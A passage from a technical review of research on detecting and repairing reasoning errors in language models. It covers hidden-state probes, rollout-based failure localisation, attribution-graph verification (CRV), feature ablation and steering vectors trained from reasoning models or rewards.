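Pairing each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones makes 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a right answer to the easy question scores higher than a wrong answer to the hard one. In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the right answer to the hard question scores lower than the wrong answer to the easy one. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But a system that used this probe to choose among the ten answers to the hard question would be right one time in ten, the same as picking at random.

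Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}} .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82. If researchers collect only one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero, and even a perfect pooled AUROC is no evidence that the probe can tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

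A probe can score well across many problems by detecting how hard each problem is, even if it can't tell good traces from bad ones on the same problem. On 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted success from the difficulty of the problem, without looking at the trace being scored, and reached an AUROC of 0.873. He also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first few tokens of a trace. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among traces of the same problem, no better than chance. In a separate test with two small models, features of the first 512 tokens raised AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.85, but that test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

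A probe that detects only difficulty is still useful, because a system could give hard questions more attempts or decline to answer them. Piotrowski and colleagues propose a similar method, in which the model answers once and takes a majority vote over further attempts only if the first one scores low. Difficulty alone would not help STEP choose between traces, because all its traces answer the same question. Liang and colleagues tested their scorer on Qwen3-4B by comparing right and wrong traces only within each question. It ranked them better than token confidence did, even early in the trace.

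Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. A *looped model* passes each token through the same layers several times, and Ouro-RLTT uses its 48 layers four times. The questions were artificial logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states only up to the 48th token of the answer, and Kirin left out answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

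Across questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new questions and added facts about each one, such as how many steps its proof needs, to the baseline. This baseline reached 0.681 without any hidden states, and the probe alone reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Much of the probe's apparent predictive power could therefore come from detecting which questions are hard.

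The probe can't use difficulty to tell apart a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It still scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%, while the baseline managed 52%. So the hidden states contained some information about the attempt itself. In most pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner, and the probe was right in 76% of those, compared with 52% of the others. It may have been detecting that the model was rushing to a conclusion.

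A text classifier given the same 48 tokens did about as well within questions, at 72%, so the information was also in the text itself. On GSM8K, the probe scored the right answer higher in only 53% of pairs, and in 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals include chance.

Kirin also tested the probe in a small version of STEP's method. The model began six answers to each of 180 harder puzzles, and the probe kept two of them after 80 tokens and later chose between them. This method solved 45.6% of the puzzles, compared with 40.6% when the model finished three answers and the probe chose one. The interval for the difference was −2 to +12 points, and dropping answers would have taken slightly more tokens than finishing three.

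Once all the answers were finished, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the answers' agreement, length and token confidence. This is compatible with the benefit that Liang and colleagues found from weighting the vote, because their scorer reads entire traces, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long, and they compared it with agreement alone.

### Three ways for a trace to fail

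Even when we can reliably predict that a trace will fail, we still don't know what to do about it, because a fresh attempt would help with some problems while others are beyond the model. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used rollouts to separate these cases, then tested whether probes could do the same without rollouts.

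For a wrong trace, they estimate the chance of success after step $t$ from $K$ rollouts:

$$\hat p_t = \frac{\text{rollouts that succeed}}{K} .$$

A low rate at one step does not mean that the trace is lost, since the model may correct itself a few steps later. The researchers therefore use the *best reachable value*, the highest success rate at step $t$ or any later step of the same trace:

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} \hat p_{t'} .$$

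They call the trace *recoverable* at step $t$ if this value is above 0.1. The table below gives invented counts of successes in eight rollouts for one wrong trace of each type.

| Step 0 (problem alone) | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capability gap |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Lost at step 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Near miss |

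In a *capability gap*, the trace is unrecoverable from the start. In a *near miss*, it is recoverable at every step that the researchers tested, even though the model's final answer is wrong. The middle row shows a trace that becomes unrecoverable partway. No rollout succeeds from step 4, but three succeed from step 6, so the trace becomes unrecoverable only at step 8. Subhnil and colleagues call the step where this happens a PIT step, and this report calls it the *unrecoverable step*. In the shopping problem it is step 4.

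The main data came from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that each wrote 144,000 traces for hard mathematics problems. The researchers tested about every second step with 8 rollouts and some steps with 16. Of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong traces, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% became unrecoverable partway, and 9% were near misses. A "capability gap" means only that almost no rollout succeeded. The model might still have solved some of these problems with more attempts or with more than 4,096 tokens per rollout.

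Their main probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states from two layers at each step and learns from final answers. It distinguished right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared, reached 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum evidence that the probe detects information beyond the text. These scores also compare traces from different questions. When the researchers controlled for difficulty, length and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.72.

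They then looked at wrong traces that the probe had missed, meaning that at the final step it gave them at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Unrecoverable partway | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The same probe is well calibrated, with an error of about 0.02, which is possible because only about one trace in six is wrong. If the probe gives 100 traces a score of 0.8 and 80 of them are right, its probability is exactly correct, yet a cutoff of 0.5 misses all 20 wrong traces. A higher cutoff would catch more of them but also flag more right ones, so the 81% figure depends on the cutoff. The gap between the types is harder to dismiss. For the larger model, the probe still missed traces lost partway about 12 points more often than near misses after controls for difficulty, length,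 answer position and the model's initial chance of success. For the smaller model, the gap was only about 4 points.

This pattern makes the probe less useful for deciding when to try again. Traces that became unrecoverable partway began with a reasonable chance of success, so a new attempt could often solve the problem, but the probe flags fewer than one in five of them. One plausible reason is that a trace fully on a wrong path shows as little uncertainty as a correct one, while a near miss still shows some.

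The hidden states do contain the information needed to separate the types. The first probe scored a trace lost partway above a near miss in 76% of pairs, while a second probe, which read the same states but learned from rollout success rates, did so in 40%. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so Subhnil and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the labels alone. Another classifier, which read transcoder features from a finished wrong trace, separated capability gaps from traces lost partway with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method that did not use hidden states. This classifier could help decide whether another attempt is worthwhile, but only after the trace has ended.

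Bulut compared continuing with starting over for 13 long partial traces from which most continuations succeeded. Continuing did better in all nine cases where he could match the total number of tokens exactly. But with up to 8,192 tokens, fresh attempts also succeeded at least three-quarters of the time on 11 of the 13 problems. Continuing therefore saved tokens more than it made new problems solvable. Restarting is a reasonable remedy when a partial trace looks bad, but it wastes tokens if the alarm is false.

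### Locating the unrecoverable step

A system that could find the unrecoverable step could go back to just before it and keep the good work. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find this step. The probe reads a complete wrong trace and picks one step, which counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the one found by rollouts.

They compared the probe with a rule that looks only at length. For a trace with $L$ steps, the rule predicts

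$$t = \mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where researchers fit the single number $f$ on other traces. With $f = 0.75$, it predicts step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. This works fairly well because traces tend to become unrecoverable late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through.

No single probe that the researchers tried located the step better than trace length did. On 2,289 traces from the smaller model, the length rule was right 46.9% of the time and the probe 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates the success rate at each step, and it was right 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule.

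The probe and the rule disagreed about whether a trace was a hit for roughly a third of the traces, so the probe was not simply imitating the rule. Averaging five versions of the probe gave 2.6 points more than the rule under one training setup (interval 0.2 to 5.0) and an inconclusive gain under another. So some information about the step seems to be readable from the hidden states.

Two flaws in the data could hide more of it. Because of an indexing error, the probes read hidden states from slightly too early in the trace, and for about half of the traces the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because 4 to 16 rollouts give only a rough success rate. When the researchers labeled the same traces in a second collection with a different number of rollouts, 84 of 815 traces labeled as lost partway in one collection got a different label in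 the other. They consider the noisy labels the more serious problem.

A monitor that works while the model is writing also faces a limit that better data cannot remove. Whether a trace is lost at step 8 depends on the best success rate at that step and all later ones, and the later steps have not been written yet. If the trace could continue in ways that lead to different best rates, no function of the text so far can give the exact value. A probe could still estimate the average over possible continuations, which might be enough to decide whether to stop. The experiment does not test this limit directly, because the probe that points to a step reads the whole trace.

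Rollouts remain the more dependable way to find the step, but they take a lot of compute. A search that tested every second step and then narrowed down the interval came within two steps of the reference in 80% of cases. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the search used the same rollouts that had defined the reference. The search tested an average of 6.6 points in each trace, with at least four rollouts at each point, so examining a single failure took more than 26 continuations on average.

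## Tracing a wrong step through the model's internal computation

Rollouts can show where a trace went wrong, but not what the model computed at that point. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta and the University of Edinburgh (2026) investigate this by mapping how the model's internal features influence one another at the end of a step. Their method, *Circuit-based Reasoning Verification* (CRV), uses the map to predict whether the step is right. In two cases, they also used the map to choose a feature to change, and the model then got the answer right.

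### From a step to a graph

The model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that writes short solutions and rarely goes back over them. CRV works as follows:

1. Train a transcoder for each of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks and put it in the block's place. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps at most the 128 most active ones for any token.
2. At the last token of a reasoning step, build an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones.
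3. Keep the nodes and arrows that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarize them in a fixed list of numbers.
4. Give that list to a classifier made of many small decision trees, trained on steps labeled right or wrong.

The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$, in the notation of *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

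where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target. For example, a feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 adds 1.2 to its target, and one with activation 2 and weight −0.25 subtracts 0.5. The contributions add up this simply only because the software holds the model's attention patterns fixed. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the graph therefore leaves out any effect that a feature has on where the model attends. If a model goes wrong because it attends to the wrong bracket, the graph can show the consequences but not the cause.

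The list of numbers has three parts. The first describes the graph as a whole, for instance how many features are active and how probable the top next token is. The second describes the nodes, such as their average and highest activations and how many lie in each layer. The third describes the connections, such as how dense they are and how short the path is from the prompt to the output. The list doesn't include what any feature represents.

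The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. A larger Llama model labeled each step. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, they kept a label only if a program agreed with it. They discarded everything after the first wrong step. Wrong steps made up 0.2% of the Boolean data, 1.2% of the arithmetic data and 6.6% of the GSM8K data.

### How well the graph reveals a wrong step

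The table gives AUROC for each combination of training and test data. The baseline column shows the best of ten other methods on each task. On arithmetic and GSM8K that was *energy*, a number computed from the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and on Boolean expressions it was the probability of the top token.

| Tested on | Best baseline | CRV trained on Boolean | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on GSM8K | CRV trained on all three |
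|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

CRV beats every baseline when it trains on the task it is tested on, but it transfers poorly to other tasks. When trained on arithmetic, it scores 0.570 on GSM8K, below the energy baseline, which needs no training. Training on all three tasks brings the GSM8K score back to 0.706 and the arithmetic score to 0.905, though the Boolean score recovers only to 0.652. These results show that one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but not that it would recognize a kind missing from its training data.

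Two of the baselines are probes on hidden states, and they scored only 0.53 to 0.56. That is surprisingly low given the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose probes judged intermediate answers rather than single steps. For two of the three tasks, the best layer for the probes was layer 0, where the model has looked up its tokens but not yet computed anything from them. These probes evidently learned very little, so CRV's lead over them is weak evidence that graphs are better than hidden states.

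An AUROC of 0.702 is also too low for a useful alarm. To catch 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K, CRV has to flag 79.61% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 steps, about 66 are wrong and 934 right. CRV would catch 63 of the wrong steps and raise 744 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 6.6% if it flagged steps at random. It is a little more useful for clearing steps, since about three of the 194 steps it passes are wrong, or 1.7%. On arithmetic it flags only 37% of the right steps, but wrong steps are so rare there that about 97% of its alarms would still be false.

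It is also unclear how much of the GSM8K signal comes from the faulty computation itself. The researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being judged. This lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic but made almost no difference on GSM8K (0.703 against 0.702). On GSM8K, CRV may therefore mostly detect situations in which a mistake is likely.

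The method may rely partly on the length of the text. In their conference poster, Zhao and colleagues plot five graph statistics for GSM8K, and the total number of active features separates right from wrong steps most clearly. But each transcoder keeps at most 128 features per token, or 4,096 across 32 layers, so this total depends mainly on the number of tokens. The plotted range of half a million to two million corresponds to texts of roughly 120 to 490 tokens. A wrong step is always the last one kept from its trace, while the right steps include all the opening steps, so length alone should carry some information about correctness, but none of the ten baselines tests this.

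The evidence is better on arithmetic, because CRV kept its lead when the researchers tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately. Even there, the statistics about the graph's connections mattered least. Removing them lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about individual nodes lowered it to 0.883.

### Switching off a multiplication feature

The researchers then tested whether changing a feature could correct a mistake. The model had to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), where the inner brackets come first. It added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV flagged this step, and the classifier's most important statistics pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this activation in the graph to one feature in the last layer, number 91814, which they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up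 to the mistake and set that feature to zero.

| Step | Original trace | With the feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| 3 | 98 + 7 = 105 | 7 × 21 = 147 |
| Answer | 105 (wrong) | 147 (correct) |

A transcoder's output is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation. Setting feature $j$ to zero therefore changes the output $m$ of that block to

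$$m' = m - a_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction. This is steering with a single feature, at a strength that exactly cancels it.

The second repair fixed an error in evaluating (−(5+(4\*9))). The model correctly reached 41 but then treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. The researchers suspected that a multiplication signal was missing, so they amplified a multiplication feature just before the mistake. The model then correctly wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

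These repairs show that changing one feature at the right moment can correct the next step and lead to a correct solution. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the graph signatures are causally involved in the errors, but two successes are weak evidence for that. They do not report how many repairs they attempted, how often one worked, or how many correct steps the same change would have made wrong. By contrast, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), which guides a small model's choice of a few tokens, reports that the model gained correct answers on 152 of 400 problems and lost them on 3.

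The feature's location also limits what we can learn from the first repair. The last feed-forward block adds its output just before the model scores the next token, so switching off a feature there cannot change how the model processed the brackets. It can only make some next words less likely, presumably including "Multiply". Forbidding that word might have had the same effect, and so might a fresh attempt, since the model solves about 95% of expressions with three operators. A convincing test would compare the repair with both alternatives and with switching off other equally active features.

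The two cases also call for opposite changes to the same kind of feature. Someone has to work out whether multiplication is too strong or too weak, which is easy when the correct next step is known. Labeling a feature "multiplication" also takes judgment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that all earlier circuit tracing relied on people inspecting examples to decide what each feature does, and they propose an automatic way to describe groups of features.

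A change that helps one chosen trace can cause errors when applied to every problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment that amplified three supposed reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, on every problem. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The experiment does not contradict the two repairs, because it used SAE features and did not target a particular mistake, but it shows why a repair rate should be reported with the number of errors the change introduces.

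### A substitute for the original model

Transcoders only approximate the original blocks, so, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, an explanation built on them applies first to the substitute model. One safeguard is to test the explanation's predictions on the original model. In an earlier experiment, researchers replaced a Texas feature with a California one, and the original model answered "Sacramento". Zhao and colleagues state that once the transcoders are in place, all their analysis uses the modified model. This apparently includes the repairs, and they do not report how accurately that model solves the three tasks.

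The gap can be large. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes tests of *cross-layer transcoders*, a related design in which a feature can write to several later layers. When these fully replaced a model's feed-forward computation, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Correction terms can make the two models agree exactly, but these terms are valid only for the prompt they were computed on.

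The computation CRV requires is another obstacle. The 32 transcoders have about 34 billion weights in total, four times as many as the model, and the researchers trained them on 32 high-end GPUs. Every reasoning step also needs its own graph. Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes orders of magnitude more resources than methods that read text or hidden states, and they present it as a scientific instrument rather than a checker for routine use.

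### Attempts to repair errors at scale

Most later work with attribution graphs tries to detect errors. *CodeCircuit* (2026) computes similar statistics for lines of generated code, and *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses graphs to recognize answers that are unfaithful to retrieved documents. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on realistic benchmarks and found no single structural measure that cleanly separated them into types.

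Studies that measure repair over many problems locate the responsible parts of the model in other ways. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, collected GSM8K problems that the same Llama model got wrong and had another language model correct the solutions with as few changes as possible. They then searched for rows of the feed-forward weight matrices that they could switch off to make correct solutions more likely, while preserving solutions that were already right.

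Switching off 1.40% of the rows raised accuracy on the collected failures from 6% to 69%, but this gain is inflated because most of those failures had also guided the search. Accuracy on the public GSM8K benchmark rose only from 73% to 76%. This is a net gain, and the researchers do not report how many right answers became wrong. Retraining the selected rows brought GSM8K accuracy to 77% but lowered accuracy on a separate test of multi-step arithmetic from 73% to 68%.

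The choice of rows mattered. In smaller experiments on single types of mistake, the selected rows raised accuracy to at least 90%, while random selections of the same size, optimized the same way, averaged at most 13.5%. But in Qwen3-8B, a second model, the same rows repaired far fewer problems when the researchers reworded them, with an average gain of 15 points. So the search had partly found rows that matter for a particular wording.

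In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) first look for the token at which a trace goes wrong. They cut a wrong trace after each token in turn and let the model finish it, always taking the most likely next token. The *pivotal token* is the first one that changes the final answer from right to wrong. In one example, a solution about absent pupils goes wrong when "6 girls were absent, but" continues with "no" instead of "the". They then find the attention heads and feed-forward neurons that favor the better token, and train only those.

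They also trained versions in which any component could change. The table shows accuracy in percent on new instances of the same 100 problem templates. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Before training | Selected components | Any component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
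| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |

Accuracy depended more on finding the right token than on restricting the training to selected components, which made almost no difference. When the researchers used the first token at which a right and a wrong trace differ, often harmlessly, Gemma-2-9B reached only 84.8% and Gemma-2-2B only 44.0%. Most of the benefit thus came from knowing where the reasoning went wrong. Prakash and colleagues located that point by running the model to the end and checking its answers.

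## Steering vectors that trigger checking and backtracking

Repairing a particular mistake requires knowing where it is. A steering vector for a general behavior, such as rechecking the last result, could help before anyone has located the mistake, because it might lead the model to find it.

### Turning a habit up or down

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for models fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The models worked on 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labeled the passages where they backtracked (gave up one approach for another), expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. Each vector is the average hidden state over one behavior's passages minus the average over all the traces. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally made its behavior more frequent,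 and subtracting it made the behavior rarer. The experiment didn't measure whether the extra backtracking corrected any errors.

Fine-tuning a model to reason seems to teach it to backtrack by using a direction already present in the base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on reasoning traces from its fine-tuned version and computed a steering vector from the base model's hidden states about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. Adding this vector made the fine-tuned model write "wait" and "hmm" more often but had no such effect on the base model. The direction is only part of the mechanism, though, since it was also active throughout stretches of text with no backtracking.

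Making a model backtrack more does not necessarily reduce its errors. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found that 84% to 89% of traces from three 32-billion-parameter models propose only one distinct answer, which the model states five to nine times on average. They asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposal and computed a direction that separates high ratings from low ones. Steering toward low confidence from the middle of a trace added almost five proposals and about 2,500 tokens, with little change in accuracy. Steering toward high confidence shortened the traces. If a model keeps confirming the same answer, checking again will correct little, so a useful method also has to choose when to trigger a check.

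### Borrowing a trained model's timing

In a later paper, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, take the timing from a reasoning model and let its base model do the writing. They build this hybrid as follows:

1. Collect the reasoning model's traces for about 12,000 questions and average the hidden states within each sentence. Train a very small SAE on these averages, with at most three features active per sentence. The chosen SAEs have only 5 to 15 features, so each feature stands for a kind of sentence, such as performing a calculation, breaking down the problem or declaring an answer.
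2. Have the base model read the reasoning model's traces, and mark every token where it would have written something else. Label each of these disagreements with the SAE feature that is most active in the reasoning model's hidden state.
3. Train one steering vector for each kind, together with a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token at the disagreements. The base model's weights stay fixed.
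4. To solve a new problem, run both models. Where their most likely next tokens agree, write that token. Where they differ, use the SAE to select a kind $c$, steer the base model, and let it write the token.

The change to the base model's hidden state is

$$h' = h + \alpha_c(h)\,v_c ,$$

which differs from ordinary steering in that the strength $\alpha_c$ depends on the current hidden state.

The researchers tried this on nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, learned by reinforcement learning. Four learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, and one, QwQ-32B, learned from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The measure is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

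$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}} .$$

For ORZ-32B on MATH500, for example, recovery is (81.8 − 61.1)/(95.8 − 61.1), or 60%. The first three number columns below give percent accuracy on MATH500. The recovery column averages over GSM8K, MATH500 and another set of MATH problems.

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Average recovery | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
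|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% | 23.4% |
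| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% | 22.7% |

The average recovery is about 76% for the ORZ models, with roughly 5% to 12% of tokens steered. For the models that learned from other traces, the reported average recovery is 11%, but this includes QwQ-32B. The four R1 models alone average about 8%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. This supports Yue and colleagues in the dispute over RLVR. The best evidence comes from comparing the three 32-billion-parameter pairs, which share one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, the hybrid gained 21 points with ORZ-32B as its guide and only about 5 with either of the others.

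The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation: their method of training vectors may work poorly for the imitating models. The 32-billion-parameter hybrids guided by those models needed steering at about twice as many tokens, so a few vectors had to make up for more differences. The hybrids also recovered a larger share of the gain from reinforcement learning when that gain was small. Reinforcement learning had added only 9 points to the smallest model's MATH500 score, nearly all of which the hybrid regained, but it had added 35 points to the largest model's score, and that hybrid fell 14 points short.

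Part of the gap may come from differences in the prompts. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. A better prompt might have raised the base model's score without any steering. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in another model, where opening with "Alright" recovered a third of the improvement.

Control experiments on two of the ORZ pairs show that both the kind of sentence and the timing matter. The complete method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the kind of sentence at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered −8% of the gap for the smaller model and 28% for the larger.

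One problem asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, and tries specific values. With $a=8$, $b=-8$ and $c=1$, it reaches 17, the correct answer, which the base model alone misses. The trace never proves that no other values do better, so this is another correct answer with incomplete reasoning. Such rechecking was a small part of what the steering did. In the ORZ hybrids, the most frequent kinds of steering were mostly for calculation, planning and stating answers.

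The hybrid can be used to explain what outcome-based training did, but it cannot replace that training, because someone has to train the reasoning model first and then run it beside the base model at every token. The hybrid takes more computation than the reasoning model alone and was less accurate in 26 of the 27 comparisons.

### Vectors that learn from the reward

The reward can also train steering vectors directly, without a reasoning model to imitate. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) add a vector, initialized to zero, to each layer's output and train only these vectors with RLVR. The update resembles GRPO, except that an attempt's advantage is just its reward minus the group's average. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this method trains about 100,000 numbers.

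The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks. All columns use random sampling except the second, where the base model always picks its most likely token.

| Model | Base, sampled | Base, most likely token | Trained vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

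The vectors recover 97% of the gain from full fine-tuning for Qwen and 96% for Llama. Turning off random sampling alone gives about a third of Qwen's gain and two thirds of Llama's (second column), so a good part of what the training achieved was to make unlikely tokens rarer.

Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors one layer at a time. For Qwen, the best single-layer vector reached 40.1% accuracy, and the last layer's vector reached 29.4%. The last layer's vector, which can only shift the odds of the next word, mostly made "To" more likely as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the unsteered model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's effect. The vector one layer earlier favored words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and the symbol that begins a Python comment. Neither vector's effect is obviously a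 form of checking, but the vectors for the middle layers, which worked best, are harder to interpret.

The method adds the same vector to a layer's output at every token of every problem, which is equivalent to changing a bias term in the model's weights. It is therefore closer to a very small fine-tuning than to a monitor that reacts to a trace, and it needs no second model at run time. The vectors only sometimes work in related models. Vectors from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the benefit of that version's own vectors, but vectors from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model lowered the accuracy of the corresponding instruction-tuned model.

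### Steering the attempts that GRPO learns from

Steering could also make the attempts in a GRPO group more varied, so that fewer groups contain only failed attempts and provide no training signal. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses steering this way, but only during training.

The researchers pair right and wrong attempts at the same problem, subtract the wrong attempt's average hidden state from the right attempt's, and group the differences into three clusters. The mean of each cluster becomes a steering vector. In later groups of eight attempts, two run without steering and two run with each of the three vectors. They update the vectors as training continues.

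A steered attempt comes from a different distribution than the model's own, so the update gives each token a weight:

$$w = \min\!\left(c,\; \frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\tilde\pi(\text{token})}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the unsteered model's probability, $\tilde\pi$ the steered model's, and $c$ a cap. If steering raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the token counts for a quarter. The correction keeps the update closer to the behavior of the model that people will use, which runs without steering. It also weakens the lesson from exactly those tokens that steering made more likely.

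With the same number of attempts per problem, the method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 4.9 points on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and by 1.9 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. A 2-billion-parameter model that also reads images improved from 50.3% to 55.7% on visual mathematics. Dr. GRPO, which changes only the training formula, reached 53.0%, so about half of that gain was possible without steering. The vectors come only from problems with both right and wrong attempts, so they can help with a problem the model always fails only if a direction learned from other problems carries over.

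*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) addresses such problems with hints. An earlier method, QuestA, shows the model the first half of a reference solution during training so that some of its attempts can succeed. But no hint is available when the finished model answers a user. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with QuestA lost 27 points in pass@8 on its training problems when the researchers removed the hints.

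Their method, ASH, trains a steering vector to stand in for the hint. For each problem $q$, the model writes four attempts with the hint and four without, all unsteered. If $o^+$ is an attempt written with the hint and $o$ one written without it, training adjusts the vector $v$ to increase

$$\log\frac{\pi^{v}(o^+\mid q)}{\pi(o^+\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi^{v}(o\mid q)}{\pi(o\mid q)} ,$$

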